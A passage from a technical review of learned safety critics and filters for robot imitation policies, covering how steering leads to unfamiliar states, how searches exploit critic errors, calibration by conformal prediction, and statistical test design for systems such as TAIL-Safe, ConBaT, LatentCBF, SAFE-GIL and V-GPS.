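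Ahmed and Begum limit their claims for TAIL-Safe to objects moved by at most 5 centimetres and turned by at most 30 degrees, in lighting that keeps them visible. They report that predictions are unreliable beyond that range. When the arm itself is far from any configuration in the training data, they find no bounded region of safe actions, so gradient ascent has no peak to reach. One of TAIL-Safe's three scores, recognizability, already measures how closely the camera image resembles the demonstrations. Engineers could use it as a separate alarm instead of relying on the critic to give unfamiliar images a low score.

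A filter can lose most of its benefit when its perception fails. In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to taxi a simulated aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing. Their switching filter kept the aircraft on the runway when it received the true position. When it had to estimate the position with a network trained on images from the demonstrations, the aircraft left the runway about as often as with no filter. Training the network on another 10,000 images from all over the runway helped only slightly, because the filter still intervened too little and too late. The safety rule was the same in all three tests, so the failures came from the position estimates.

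### The planner that fell to 33%

Steering can also lead the policy into states that the safety critic was not trained on. Ravula and Ramesh trained their barrier network on the steps of a planner that ignores obstacles, then used the network to correct that planner. With fully random obstacles, the corrected planner succeeded in only 33.0% of scenarios. They attribute the low success rate partly to the corrected planner visiting states that the uncorrected one had not, and partly to the difficulty of the task.

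Their own results suggest that the difficulty of the random task mattered more than the shift from uncorrected to corrected planning. They trained all three barrier networks on steps from an obstacle-blind planner, so the shift was also present in the two simpler tests, yet the corrected planner reached 75.6% success with one fixed obstacle and 83.8% with four possible positions. The random task added varying heights and radii, and 15,000 training scenarios spread evenly over an obstacle's four parameters give only about 11 values for each.

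They also cite the strongly negative scores before correction as evidence of the shift. But a planner that ignores obstacles runs into them, so its recordings should contain many unsafe states. Negative scores are better evidence of the correction rule's slow recovery from unsafe states, described earlier. Retraining on the corrected planner's own steps would help separate these explanations.

### Why a search finds the critic's mistakes

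A critic that judges most actions correctly can still be wrong about most of the actions a search selects. The search looks for actions the critic scores as acceptable, and these can include unsafe actions that the critic overrates.

Suppose a group of actions all have a true score of −0.1, and the critic's error on each is random with a standard deviation of 0.05. The critic gives any one of them a score above zero with a probability of 2.3%. Now suppose that n of these actions are closer to the proposed action than the nearest safe one is. A filter that takes the nearest accepted action will execute an unsafe one if the critic overrates any of the n. With independent errors, the probability is

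1 − (1 − 0.023)^n.

| Unsafe actions closer than the nearest safe one | Chance of executing one, threshold 0 (%) | Chance of executing one, threshold 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 21 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 90 | 13 |
| 1,000 | almost 100 | 74 |

A denser search also adds safe candidates, but they don't help if the filter stops at an overrated one closer to the proposal. A higher threshold helps, though a large enough search can cancel the benefit. The table overstates the effect for real critics. A smooth network makes similar errors on similar actions, so 1,000 neighbouring candidates give fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a mistake.

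Gradient steps can exploit the critic's errors in the same way, because they move towards high scores whether or not the scores are right. ConBaT's test of one to four gradient steps showed no such effect, but the test was mild because the critic was accurate on its training track and four steps is a short search.

Limiting how far steering can move an action reduces the risk of leaving the training data. TAIL-Safe shapes its critic's scores only within 0.1 of a successful action in each component, but its correction can move the action by up to 0.5. The average correction takes 2.3 steps and covers about 0.12, near the edge of the shaped region, and the longest corrections go well beyond it. A limit based on where the critic has data would be safer than one based only on computing time.

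### Training the critic on both policies' actions

LatentCBF's critic has a version of this problem because of how it is trained. If only the backup policy generates the imagined runs, the critic is trained almost exclusively on cautious actions. In the task with the bag of sweets, these runs may never include a grasp, but the filter then uses the critic to evaluate the grasping, dragging and lifting that the base policy proposes.

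Nakamura and colleagues therefore take half of the training runs from the backup policy and half from a fixed policy that performs the task. They tested this on the real arm with the fixed diagonal lift described earlier, which always spilled the sweets without a filter. A filter whose critic had trained without the task policy's runs moved the arm erratically and allowed spills in 20% of trials. A filter whose critic had trained on both kinds of runs allowed fewer spills. They plot ten runs per method, so the 20% may be only two spills.

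The fixed lift makes this a clean test of the critic. The lift does not depend on the camera image, so errors by the base policy in responding to that image cannot have caused the erratic movements.

The mixture still lacks some combinations of actions that the filter needs, because the team takes the present action and the next action from the same policy at each recorded step. For the cart, the critic would learn what happens if it coasts now and keeps coasting, or brakes now and keeps braking. But the filter needs a score for coasting one more step and then braking, which neither set of runs contains. The critic has to infer that score, and the runs in which the cart keeps coasting may pull it too low. This would make the filter overcautious rather than unsafe.

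LatentCBF also searches mostly along lines between the proposed action and the backup action. The mixed data cover the two ends of each line better than the middle, where many of the filter's corrections lie. Another remedy comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on fixed recordings. Conservative value learning lowers the scores of actions that are missing from the data, so a search is less likely to choose them, but it also lowers the scores of good actions that nobody recorded.

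### Safe, but unable to continue

Even with a perfect critic, a correction can put the base policy in a situation it cannot handle. LatentCBF reports that its robot arm stalled in 60% of trials from the third starting position, and attributes the stalls partly to this problem.

Two of Ciftci and colleagues' tests show the problem more directly. In the runway simulation, the filter given the aircraft's true position kept it on the runway, but the cloned policy never brought it back to the centre line. In a test with a small quadrotor, the filter prevented a collision with the first row of obstacles and then returned control to the policy. The policy could not steer the quadrotor back to the course, and it swung from one side of the test area to the other until the filter had to intervene again.

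Steering does not always have this effect. In a separate ConBaT test, the office car had to reach a fixed destination. The base policy succeeded in about 82% of runs and the steered policy in 94%. The critic left the already successful runs largely unchanged, so about 70% of the runs that had crashed now reached the goal. This was probably possible because Meng and colleagues had recorded 10,000 trajectories to that destination from random starting points, so wherever a correction left the car, the policy had probably learned from a similar position. LatentCBF's base policy had only 215 demonstrations of a more delicate task.

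### Linear and quadratic error

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, analyse whether it helps to have the filter in place while the policy trains. Their filter is a safety layer, a final stage that replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. They compare the imitator's total cost over T steps with the demonstrator's. If the layer is present during training, the difference is at most

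2 · ε · T · c,

where c is the largest cost of a single step and ε measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the demonstrator's. If engineers add the layer afterwards, the difference can be as large as

(4 · ε / ν) · T² · c,

where ν is the smallest share of time that the demonstrator spends in any state it visits. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the cost depends only on the state.
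- The demonstrator always acts safely, and the layer changes only actions that the demonstrator never takes.
- Training brings the policy's distribution of states and actions, averaged over whole runs, within ε of the demonstrator's. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.
- For the quadratic limit, the policy trained without the layer also visits every state that the demonstrator visits.

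The distance assumption rules out ordinary behaviour cloning, which matches the demonstrator's actions only in states the demonstrator visited, and whose error can grow quadratically with the length of the run even without a safety layer. The assumption suits generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains the policy by running it in an environment while a second network is trained to distinguish its runs from the demonstrator's. A learned critic violates the assumption about the safety layer whenever it wrongly flags an action the demonstrator would have taken.

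Geiger and Straehle construct a driving example in which the quadratic growth occurs. The demonstrator always follows another car at the same speed and distance. The imitator has a small probability of accelerating by mistake at each step. Without a layer, it gets dangerously close and then drops back, spending three steps away from the demonstrator's position. A layer added after training blocks the dangerous state, so the only safe option is to move onto the side strip. The imitator never visited the strip in training, so it stays there for the rest of the run.

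The table gives the expected extra cost for a mistake probability of 0.001 (an ε of about 0.004), where each step away from the demonstrator's position has a cost of 1. The last row is the theoretical limit for that ε, and the other two rows are exact for the example.

| Safety layer | Extra cost over 10 steps | Extra cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (sometimes unsafe) | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Added after training | 0.055 | 4.9 |
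| Present during training | at most 0.08 | at most 0.80 |

Making the run ten times longer raises the cost about 89-fold with the added layer and tenfold in the other two rows. At 10 steps, the order of training hardly matters. The general limit on the cost with an added layer is much looser than the example. It is 1.6 for 10 steps and 160 for 100 steps, although the cost of a 100-step run cannot exceed 100.

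The damage occurs because the imitator cannot get back to its lane from the side strip. If it could return within ten steps, the extra cost over 100 steps would be at most about 1, even with a layer added after training. DAgger's guarantee relies on the same principle. Engineers who cannot retrain a policy with the filter in place can therefore still gain a lot by making sure the policy can recover from corrections.

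The measured difference was small. Geiger and Straehle trained two kinds of policy on about 1,500 recorded highway trajectories and measured how far each simulated car was from the real driver's position after four seconds. They tested two versions of their layer, one that checks the corners of each small box of actions and one that checks the centre and uses a slope limit to cover the rest.

| Safety layer | Gaussian policy: final error | Gaussian policy: crashed or left road (%) | Flow policy: final error | Flow policy: crashed or left road (%) |
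|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 13 | 1.22 | 11 |
| Added after training | 1.78 | 0 | 1.72 | 0 |
| In training, corner check | 1.70 | 0 | 1.69 | 0 |
| In training, centre check | 1.77 | 0 | 1.68 | 0 |

Training with the layer reduced the final error by at most 4.5% compared with adding it later, while the layer itself increased the error by 29% to 41%. Four seconds may be too short for the quadratic effect to matter, and a highway has few traps like the side strip. The experiment therefore supports adding a layer for safety but gives little reason to retrain a policy for short tasks.

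### Avoiding unfamiliar states or staying on the planned path

One way to deal with unfamiliar states is to treat them as dangerous. An uncertainty-aware filter estimates how reliable its world model's predictions are and steers away from states where they are doubtful. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this direction for LatentCBF, citing *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). Such a filter could help both the critic and the base policy, provided the states unfamiliar to one are also unfamiliar to the other.

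The approach depends on a good measure of uncertainty. Disagreement between several networks was a poor measure in two tests described earlier, one with TAIL-Safe's policy and one with a simulated car on a slippery floor. Ahmed and Begum also tried using the average action of five copies of their policy as a correction. This correction lowered the critic's score by 0.86 on average and never produced an action that was safe by the critic's measure. These results do not rule out other measures of uncertainty, but engineers should test any measure on real failures before a filter relies on it.

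Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe can also make a filter too cautious. If the demonstrations cover only a narrow path, almost every correction leads away from it. The filter may then reject a detour around an obstacle, and the robot will stop in front of the obstacle.

A path-consistent filter changes the robot's behavior less because it keeps the robot on the path the base policy planned and slows it down when necessary. Römer and colleagues (2026) propose this for diffusion policies in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, which Nakamura and colleagues cite when they discuss corrections that take a policy outside its training data. A robot arm that waits for a person to move out of the way can then continue from a position the policy chose.

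Slowing down cannot fix an unsafe path. If the planned path runs through a fixed pillar, the robot can only stop in front of it. If the robot holds the bag by its closed end, lifting it more slowly might still spill the sweets, whereas LatentCBF's sideways correction avoided the spill. Path-consistent filtering is therefore better for avoiding moving hazards than for correcting bad plans. It also needs a policy that can cope with unusual speeds, which may be a problem if the policy's input includes recent movements.

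### Collecting new labels under the steered policy

Engineers can also update the critic with data from the steered policy, as DAgger does for an imitation policy. They run the policy with the filter on, label the resulting states, add them to the old data, retrain the critic and repeat. Several rounds may be necessary because each new critic steers the robot differently and so leads it to new states. Meng and colleagues proposed this, as did Ravula and Ramesh, but neither team tested it.

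ConBaT's figures suggest that one round could require few runs in simulation. The steered car crashed in 18% of its office runs, so 128 runs would supply about 23 new failures, slightly more than the 21 crashes that gave an earlier version of the critic about half its full benefit. The new failures would also be more useful, because each comes from a case that the current critic or its correction rule handled badly. Failures become rarer as the critic improves. At a crash rate of 0.1%, collecting 23 failures would take about 23,000 runs, and on a real robot each failure would be an accident.

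New safety labels improve only the critic. To help the base policy continue after a correction, someone has to supply the right action in the states the steered robot reaches. This takes more work than labeling safety, because a viewer can see that a bag has spilled without knowing how the arm should have moved.

### Demonstrations under disturbance

SAFE-GIL trains the base policy on difficult states before anyone adds a filter. While an expert demonstrates the task, the system adds a disturbance that pushes the robot towards failure:

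executed action = expert's action + disturbance.

The recording stores the expert's own action, not the disturbed one. Suppose the expert brakes the cart at 1 m/s² and the disturbance pushes it forward at 0.8 m/s². The cart slows at only 0.2 m/s² and gets closer to the wall than the expert intended, so the expert soon has to brake harder. The recording then includes the expert's action in a state that an undisturbed expert would have avoided. Ordinary behaviour cloning on these recordings produces the policy.

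Ciftci and colleagues choose the direction of the disturbance using a safety value like the one described earlier, computed from a model of the robot and a known failure set. At each step, they draw the disturbance's maximum strength at random between zero and a chosen limit. The direction matters, since random disturbances did not make the policy safer in a simulated navigation task.

The table shows how the limit, expressed as a share of the robot's control range, affected two simulated tasks. The task cost covers only safe runs, and for the aircraft it is the mean squared distance from the centre line.

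| Task | Disturbance limit (%) | Failed runs (%) | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 20 | 19 | 2,975 |
| Wheeled robot | 40 | 11 | 3,089 |
| Wheeled robot | 60 | 7 | 3,156 |
| Aircraft on runway | 10 | 66 | 9.5 |
| Aircraft on runway | 30 | 63 | 12.6 |
| Aircraft on runway | 50 | 11 | 14.1 |

Stronger disturbances made both policies safer but slightly worse at the task. Ciftci and colleagues recommend a limit of 20% to 30% as the best compromise, but at 30% their aircraft still left the runway in 63% of runs. The right limit depends on the machine and has to be found by testing. If it is too high, the expert may be unable to prevent a crash during the demonstration.

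The real quadrotor flew four obstacle courses, two of them absent from the training data, five times each with each policy. A policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations collided in 11 of its 20 flights, and the SAFE-GIL policy in none. Adding a switching filter to the ordinary policy prevented all collisions on the easiest course but allowed them in 40% of flights on a harder one. The filter's model assumed that the quadrotor could tilt instantly, but the real one responded with a delay. The same model was good enough to choose disturbances for the demonstrations, because an error there only makes a demonstration less useful, while an error in a filter can cause a collision.

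SAFE-GIL also works with other remedies. In the runway task, adding a filter to the SAFE-GIL policy reduced failures further without much loss in performance. In the navigation task, a policy trained with both SAFE-GIL and DAgger was safer than one trained with DAgger alone and performed the task better than one trained with SAFE-GIL alone.

For tasks such as lifting the bag of sweets, engineers usually have neither a model of the motion nor a formula that defines failure. A critic trained on labelled failures could perhaps supply the direction of the disturbance. But disturbances push the robot towards danger, while a filter pushes it away, so the two can lead to different states. The expert could cover the states that follow a correction by demonstrating the task with the filter on. The recording would then show how to finish the task after each action the filter changed.

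## Testing whether the steered policy is safer

A safety filter can make a robot less safe even when each of its parts looks sound. In ConBaT's office tests, critics trained with too little decay loss caused more crashes than they prevented. Engineers find such problems by running the steered policy many times and counting the outcomes.

### What accuracy on recorded data leaves out

Steering can lead to unfamiliar states and to actions that the critic overrates. Engineers often judge a critic by how well it classifies recorded states, which does not test it on these cases because most recorded states come from the unsteered policy.

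An accuracy figure also doesn't show where the errors fall. TAIL-Safe's critic classifies 0.84% of unsafe states as safe. The 270 runs of the ablation tests contain 18,844 unsafe states, so that would be about 158 errors. If the errors were spread evenly over the 118 failed runs, they would delay each alarm by about one step, or 50 milliseconds. A failed run has about 160 unsafe states on average, so if the errors all fell in one run, the critic would have missed that failure completely. Ahmed and Begum also report that the critic missed 0.8% of the failed runs, which is one of the 118, so a whole failure may have gone undetected.

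Two critics can also classify almost equally well but steer differently. In LatentCBF's simulated car experiment, the margin functions with and without the gradient penalty had almost the same F1 score. But Nakamura and colleagues found that the minimal-change filter's corrections were 45% smaller than the switching filter's with the penalty, and only 13% smaller without it.

### A test procedure

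A fair test compares the same policy with and without the critic:

1. Before the first run, write down what counts as a failure, a stall and a success, and how long a run may last.
2. Draw starting states from the conditions in which the robot will work, and run both versions from each of them.
3. Alternate the two versions in random order, so that a change in the lighting or a worn gripper affects both.
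4. Let a checker that does not use the critic decide how each run ended.
5. Log every proposed action, every executed action and the time each decision took.
6. Report the number of failures, stalls and successes, not just one of them.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, describes a similar protocol. The person who scores the runs did not write the success criteria, the runs are blind, and image overlays help to restore each starting position. The review cites one team's rule of 50 hardware runs and 200 simulated runs for each combination of task, policy and condition, and notes that the team set these numbers without deriving them. TAIL-Safe's tests use the same numbers of runs.

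Ravula and Ramesh use a separate program to check for collisions, so that "learned models never certify their own success". The program rebuilds the arm from simple shapes and computes its exact distance from each obstacle. It checks only the planned waypoints, so it could miss a collision that happens between them. TAIL-Safe's comparison of correction rates, described earlier, had no such independent check.

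Reporting several outcomes separately shows how a system fails. Ravula and Ramesh's original classifier-based planner succeeded in 70.5% of 1,000 scenarios. In 9.3% it avoided the obstacle but never reached the goal, in 8.7% it reached the goal but hit the obstacle, and in the remaining 11.5% it hit the obstacle and never reached the goal. A stricter threshold might reduce the collisions, but it would probably increase the share of plans that never reach the goal.

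The report should use the action log to give the share of steps that the filter changed, the average change over all steps (not only the changed ones), and the largest single change. It should also give any loss in task performance. Meng and colleagues found that when ConBaT's car had to drive to a fixed destination, the critic raised the success rate, but the average distance to the goal also grew by 64%. The extra distance came from runs where the base policy would have crashed.

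The useful measure of delay is the time from camera image to executed action, including the slowest cases. TAIL-Safe's figure of 2.8 milliseconds covers the critic and a correction step, but not perception. The image networks run separately ten times per second, and the filter reuses their latest results, so the information it uses can be two decisions old. If a filter slows the robot's control loop, engineers should also test the base policy at the slower rate, because changing the control rate changes the system being tested, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

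The length of the runs also matters, because a crash rate per run means little without it. In the office, 45 of 128 runs crashed with the base policy and 23 of 128 with the critic, a reduction of 49%, but the steered cars also drove further. Per step, the crash rate fell by 59%, from 1.0 to 0.42 crashes per 10,000 steps. If the danger is the same at every step, runs of 110 steps, the length of the training runs, would crash only about 1.1% of the time without the critic and 0.5% with it.

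### What matched starts add

Running the policy with and without the critic from the same starting points shows which failures the critic prevented and which it caused. ConBaT's test with a fixed destination used 128 starting points. The published success rates, 94.44% and 12.69 points lower, match 119 and 103 successes out of 126, so two runs may be missing from each count.

On those numbers the critic gained 16 successes overall. It may have rescued 16 runs and spoilt none, or rescued 21 and spoilt 5. Anyone who plans to use the filter would want to know about those five, which the total doesn't show. McNemar's test, the standard comparison for paired runs, uses only the starts where the two versions ended differently and calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided. That would happen about once in 33,000 times for 16 to 0, and about once in 400 for 21 to 5.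 Meng and colleagues' plot suggests a split close to 16 to 0, since the runs that already succeeded hardly changed.

According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes 57 matched pairs, fewer than two independent groups would need. Measuring a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for imitation policies that lets engineers stop early. It takes 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer than a comparable test. Engineers have to choose such a test in advance, because stopping an ordinary test as soon as the result looks good produces too many false successes.

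### No failures in n runs

A policy that fails with probability p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Example | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate (%) |
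|---|---|---|
| 20 | LatentCBF, one starting position | 14 |
| 50 | TAIL-Safe, one task on the real arm | 6 |
| 60 | LatentCBF, all starting positions | 5 |
| 128 | ConBaT, training track | 2.3 |
| 200 | TAIL-Safe, one task in simulation | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | none of these systems | 0.1 |

To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 runs, a team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it needs about 4,700 runs in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. A real arm that completes one run per minute, including scene resets, would take 50 hours to do 3,000 runs. The policy's true failure rate also has to be well below 1 in 1,000 for it to have a good chance of passing. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would complete 3,000 runs without a failure only 5% of the time, while one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 74% of the time.

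The limits assume that the runs are independent, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or follow one another without a break. The limits also apply only to the mix of starts in the test. Twenty of LatentCBF's 60 runs started where the base policy never spilled the sweets, so they could show whether the filter interfered needlessly but not whether it prevented spills. The other 40 runs give a limit of about 7%.

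### Setting the threshold on held-out failures

A critic's score is not a probability, so a threshold of 0.2 has no fixed meaning. TAIL-Safe reports a calibration error of 0.37, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Ahmed and Begum call this reasonable. The gap is 37 percentage points, which is poor, if the scale runs from 0 to 1, but it is tiny if the figure is a percentage.

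Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the ranking of held-out scores, whatever their scale. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* gives the rule for individual unsafe actions. Adapted to whole runs and to a critic whose high scores mean safety, it works as follows:

1. Set aside n failed runs of the base policy that played no part in training the critic.
2. From each run take one number, the lowest score that the critic gave while a correction could still have helped, for example up to 20 steps before the failure.
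3. Choose the share δ of failures that the filter may miss, and compute k = δ(n + 1), rounded down.
4. Set the threshold η to the k-th largest of the n numbers, and intervene whenever the score is at or below η.

Suppose there are 99 failed runs and δ is 5%, so k is 5. If the five largest numbers are 0.41, 0.33, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22, the threshold is 0.22. The filter misses a new failing run only if that run's number is above 0.22, which would put it among the five largest of all 100. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

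This argument holds no matter how good the critic is. However, a poor critic gets a high threshold and raises many false alarms, so engineers also have to count how many successful runs the same threshold would disturb. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that most anomaly detectors calibrate the rate of false alarms instead, and that calibrating the rate of misses requires unsafe examples. The number of failed runs limits how small δ can be, since k must be at least 1. A miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 failed runs, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

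The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 failures the team might have collected. Some sets give too low a threshold. With 99 failures, there is a one in twenty chance that the true miss rate is above about 9%.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction in this way for a filter on a diffusion policy. It computes one score per trajectory and uses these scores to set a threshold for when a fallback controller should take over because the next batch of actions is likely to spill a bottle. It uses one score per trajectory because neighbouring states in a trajectory are nearly identical, so a hundred states from two failures contain little more information than the two failures.

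### How steering breaks the calibration

The ranking argument requires the held-out runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Failures in a simulator and on a real arm are not exchangeable, nor are runs from before and after someone moves a lamp.

Steering can also break the assumption, but only once the filter intervenes. Until then, the steered robot does exactly what the base policy would have done. So if the starts come from the same conditions, the guarantee covers the first alarm. On average, the filter will raise that alarm in time for at least 95% of the runs that would have failed without steering. The guarantee does not cover whether the correction works, or what happens in the unfamiliar states that may follow.

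*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a learned safety value and acknowledges this problem. Its calibration measures how far the critic overestimates safety, counting underestimates as zero. The filter then subtracts a high quantile of these errors from each new score. If that quantile is 0.08, a score of 0.12 becomes 0.04 and the base policy continues, while a score of 0.05 becomes −0.03 and the backup policy takes over. But the filter can switch between policies differently in use than during calibration, so the method also certifies the combined policy on fresh runs. When none of n fresh runs fails, such a check gives the same limit on the failure rate as the rule of three.

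Another approach widens the safety margin to allow for the shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with robots that move among agents that react to them, so every change to the robot's policy violates exchangeability. The method assumes that a policy change of size r can worsen the calibration score by at most β · r, and adds that amount to the margin. For a filter that changes actions by up to 0.05, with β = 2, the threshold would rise by 0.1. A valid β is hard to find because a small correction at the moment of a grasp can change the rest of the run.

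ACoFi, the method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), adjusts the switching threshold while the robot runs. It compares the critic's value for the present state with an updated value after the next observation, and changes the threshold according to the difference. In tests it took fewer unsafe actions than filters with fixed thresholds, without excessive switching. However, its guarantee limits only the average rate over time of actions that the learned critic scores as unsafe, so it could hold even during a crash if the critic wrongly scored the robot's actions as clearly safe.

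### ConBaT against nine other methods

Meng and colleagues compared ConBaT with nine other methods in the simulated office, where the car steers by laser scan. They ran each method 128 times, for up to 5,000 steps per run. ConBaT had the lowest collision rate and the longest average run. The table lists the costs for eight of the ten methods.

| Method | Main source of information | Training time | Runtime (s) |
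|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Safe recordings | 8 h 6 min | 580 |
| GAIL | Safe recordings and its own runs | Over 24 h | 546 |
| PPO | Rewards | Over 24 h | 561 |
| TRPO | Rewards | Over 24 h | 559 |
| SAC | Rewards | Over 24 h | 565 |
| Predictive control | Map of nearby obstacles | None | 35,580 |
| Base transformer | Safe recordings for the policy | 11 h 2 min | 667 |
| ConBaT | Safe and unsafe recordings | 12 h 5 min | 852 |

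PPO, TRPO and SAC are reinforcement learning methods that received a reward of 0.1 for each step without a collision and −3 for a crash. The other two methods, CPO and SABLAS, each trained for about 12 hours under a rule that the shortest laser beam stay longer than 0.1 metres.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the methods received very different information. The cloning methods had no crashes in their training data, the reinforcement learners got examples of crashes only by crashing, and the predictive controller had the map. The comparison may help someone choose a complete system, but it can't show that the critic makes better use of the same information. The predictive controller was also probably not a strong baseline. It looked at most ten steps ahead, whereas the collision-free demonstrations came from a search-based predictive controller.

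The cleanest comparison is between the base transformer, which crashed in 45 of 128 runs, and the same network with the critic, which crashed in 23. If the runs are independent, the true difference is probably between 7 and 28 percentage points. But the 23 crashes come from the best of 50 settings for the correction step, which could exaggerate the benefit. If the critic had no effect and every setting had a true crash rate of 35%, the best of the 50 would still show a rate of about 26% on average, assuming 128 independent runs per setting. ConBaT's 18% is well below that, so the critic very probably helps. Its benefit may be smaller than it appears, though, because the best setting would also show about 18% if all 50 had a true rate of 27%.

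This is an upper estimate of the effect, because chance tends to shift the results of settings tested on the same starting points in the same direction. Choosing the setting on one group of starting points and reporting its result on another would remove the problem.

The runtimes are also hard to interpret, because ConBaT took 28% longer than its base network but its cars drove 24% more steps before crashing or running out of time. If timing stopped when a car crashed, each step took only about 3% longer. In the comparison of network types, which ran on other hardware, the total rose by just 7%. Reporting the time per decision would have shown directly how much ConBaT slows the policy.

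### TAIL-Safe's rise to 100%

Ahmed and Begum report the following results. The last column is the average number of corrections per run.

| Test | Runs per condition | Success without critic (%) | Success with critic (%) | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a sweet, simulation | 200 | 20.0 | 100 | 0.63 |
| Moving it to a bowl, simulation | 200 | 23.3 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Picking a sweet, real arm | 50 | 25.0 | 100 | 0.80 |
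| Moving it to a bowl, real arm | 50 | 20.0 | 100 | 0.85 |

As noted earlier, two of the baseline rates, 23.3% and 25.0%, cannot come from the stated number of runs. They could come from smaller tests, such as 7 successes in 30 runs (23.3%) and 5 in 20 (25.0%). If the real arm's baseline was 5 in 20, its true success rate could be from about 9% to 49%. Even 49% is far below 50 successes in 50 runs, so this error alone would not overturn the result.

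More seriously, the number of corrections in the simulated picking task seems too low given how often the base policy failed alone. Runs averaged 0.63 corrections, so at most 63% had any correction, and at least 37% must have succeeded on the base policy's own actions. Alone, the base policy succeeded in only 20% of runs. With 200 runs per condition, chance would very rarely produce such a gap. The runs with the critic may have had easier starts, or the count may leave out some corrections. In the real tests, at least 20% and 15% of runs had no correction by the same calculation, which is compatible with baselines of 25% and 20%. Matched starts and a full log of corrections would have shown which explanation is right.

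The simulated tests are also not fully independent of the critic's training, because they use the same kind of digital twin and the same range of object positions. The 50 real runs per task are fewer, but they are better evidence because real friction and contact determine whether a grasp holds.

The warning time is unclear too. The two figures mentioned earlier, 410 and 23 milliseconds, may measure different things, such as the start of a decline and the final alarm, but the paper does not define them clearly enough to tell. An average is also the wrong summary, because a very long warning before one failure does not make up for no warning before another. For the cart coasting at 4 m/s, any warning less than about a second before the crash is useless. It would be more useful to report the share of failures in which the alarm came early enough for a correction to work.

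### How far the results reach

These tests give only empirical assurance, as Ahmed and Begum acknowledge for their own system, and only for the conditions tested. TAIL-Safe was tested on two tasks with small changes in object position, and LatentCBF on one lifting task from three starting positions. ConBaT's headline figures come from one simulated track and one simulated office.

More runs narrow the statistical limits for the tested conditions but do not show what happens under other conditions. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of runs. A thousand lifts of the same bag of sweets therefore provide a sample of only one bag for judging how the filter handles others.

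Simulation can cover more conditions, but its errors affect the result. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats real runs as the standard and looks for a confidence interval that contains the true real-world score with a chosen probability. Standard methods can compute such an interval from the real runs alone, even when the score measures partial success, but it may be wide. After 50 perfect runs, Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound of 17% on the average loss, while the rule of three gives 6% for plain successes and failures. Simulated runs can narrow the interval only if there are enough real runs to show how well the simulator matches reality.

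## Critics for large robot models and language models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the cloth", and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations, so a VLA is still an imitation policy. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) points out that a VLA has no representation of what its actions will cause and no way to abstain.

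These models are so large that a separate critic is an attractive alternative to fine-tuning them. OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model (VLA), has 7 billion parameters and takes eight high-end graphics processors to fine-tune. Companies offer some other models only as an online service, so engineers can request actions but cannot change the model or compute its gradients. Most VLAs generate actions with some randomness, so an engineer can still request several actions and use a small critic to choose one.

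### Ranking sampled actions

Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, introduced this approach for large robot policies under the name value-guided policy steering (V-GPS). It works as follows:

1. Take about 175,000 recorded robot runs with written instructions. Give the last three steps of each run a reward of 0 and every earlier step a reward of −1.
2. Train a critic to predict the discounted sum of future rewards from the camera image, the instruction and an action.
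3. At each decision, sample 50 actions from the policy and execute the one with the highest score.

With the paper's discount factor of 0.98, an action that leaves 10 unrewarded steps scores about −9, and one that leaves 20 scores about −17. The critic therefore gives higher scores to actions that finish the task sooner. Its labels contain no information about harm, so knocking over a glass on the way to a quick success does not lower the score.

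On a real robot arm, with 20 trials on each of six tasks, successes rose from 29 to 53 out of 120. The time per decision rose from 75 to 120 milliseconds, within the 200 available.

More samples did not always help, because a larger search finds more of the critic's errors. In a simulated task with an aubergine, the policy alone succeeded in 49% of runs. One version of the critic raised this to 59% with 10 samples but lowered it to 35% with 100. The version that Nakamoto and colleagues preferred, which uses conservative value learning, peaked at 84% with 50 samples and fell to 63% with 100.

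### Learning from the model's own failures

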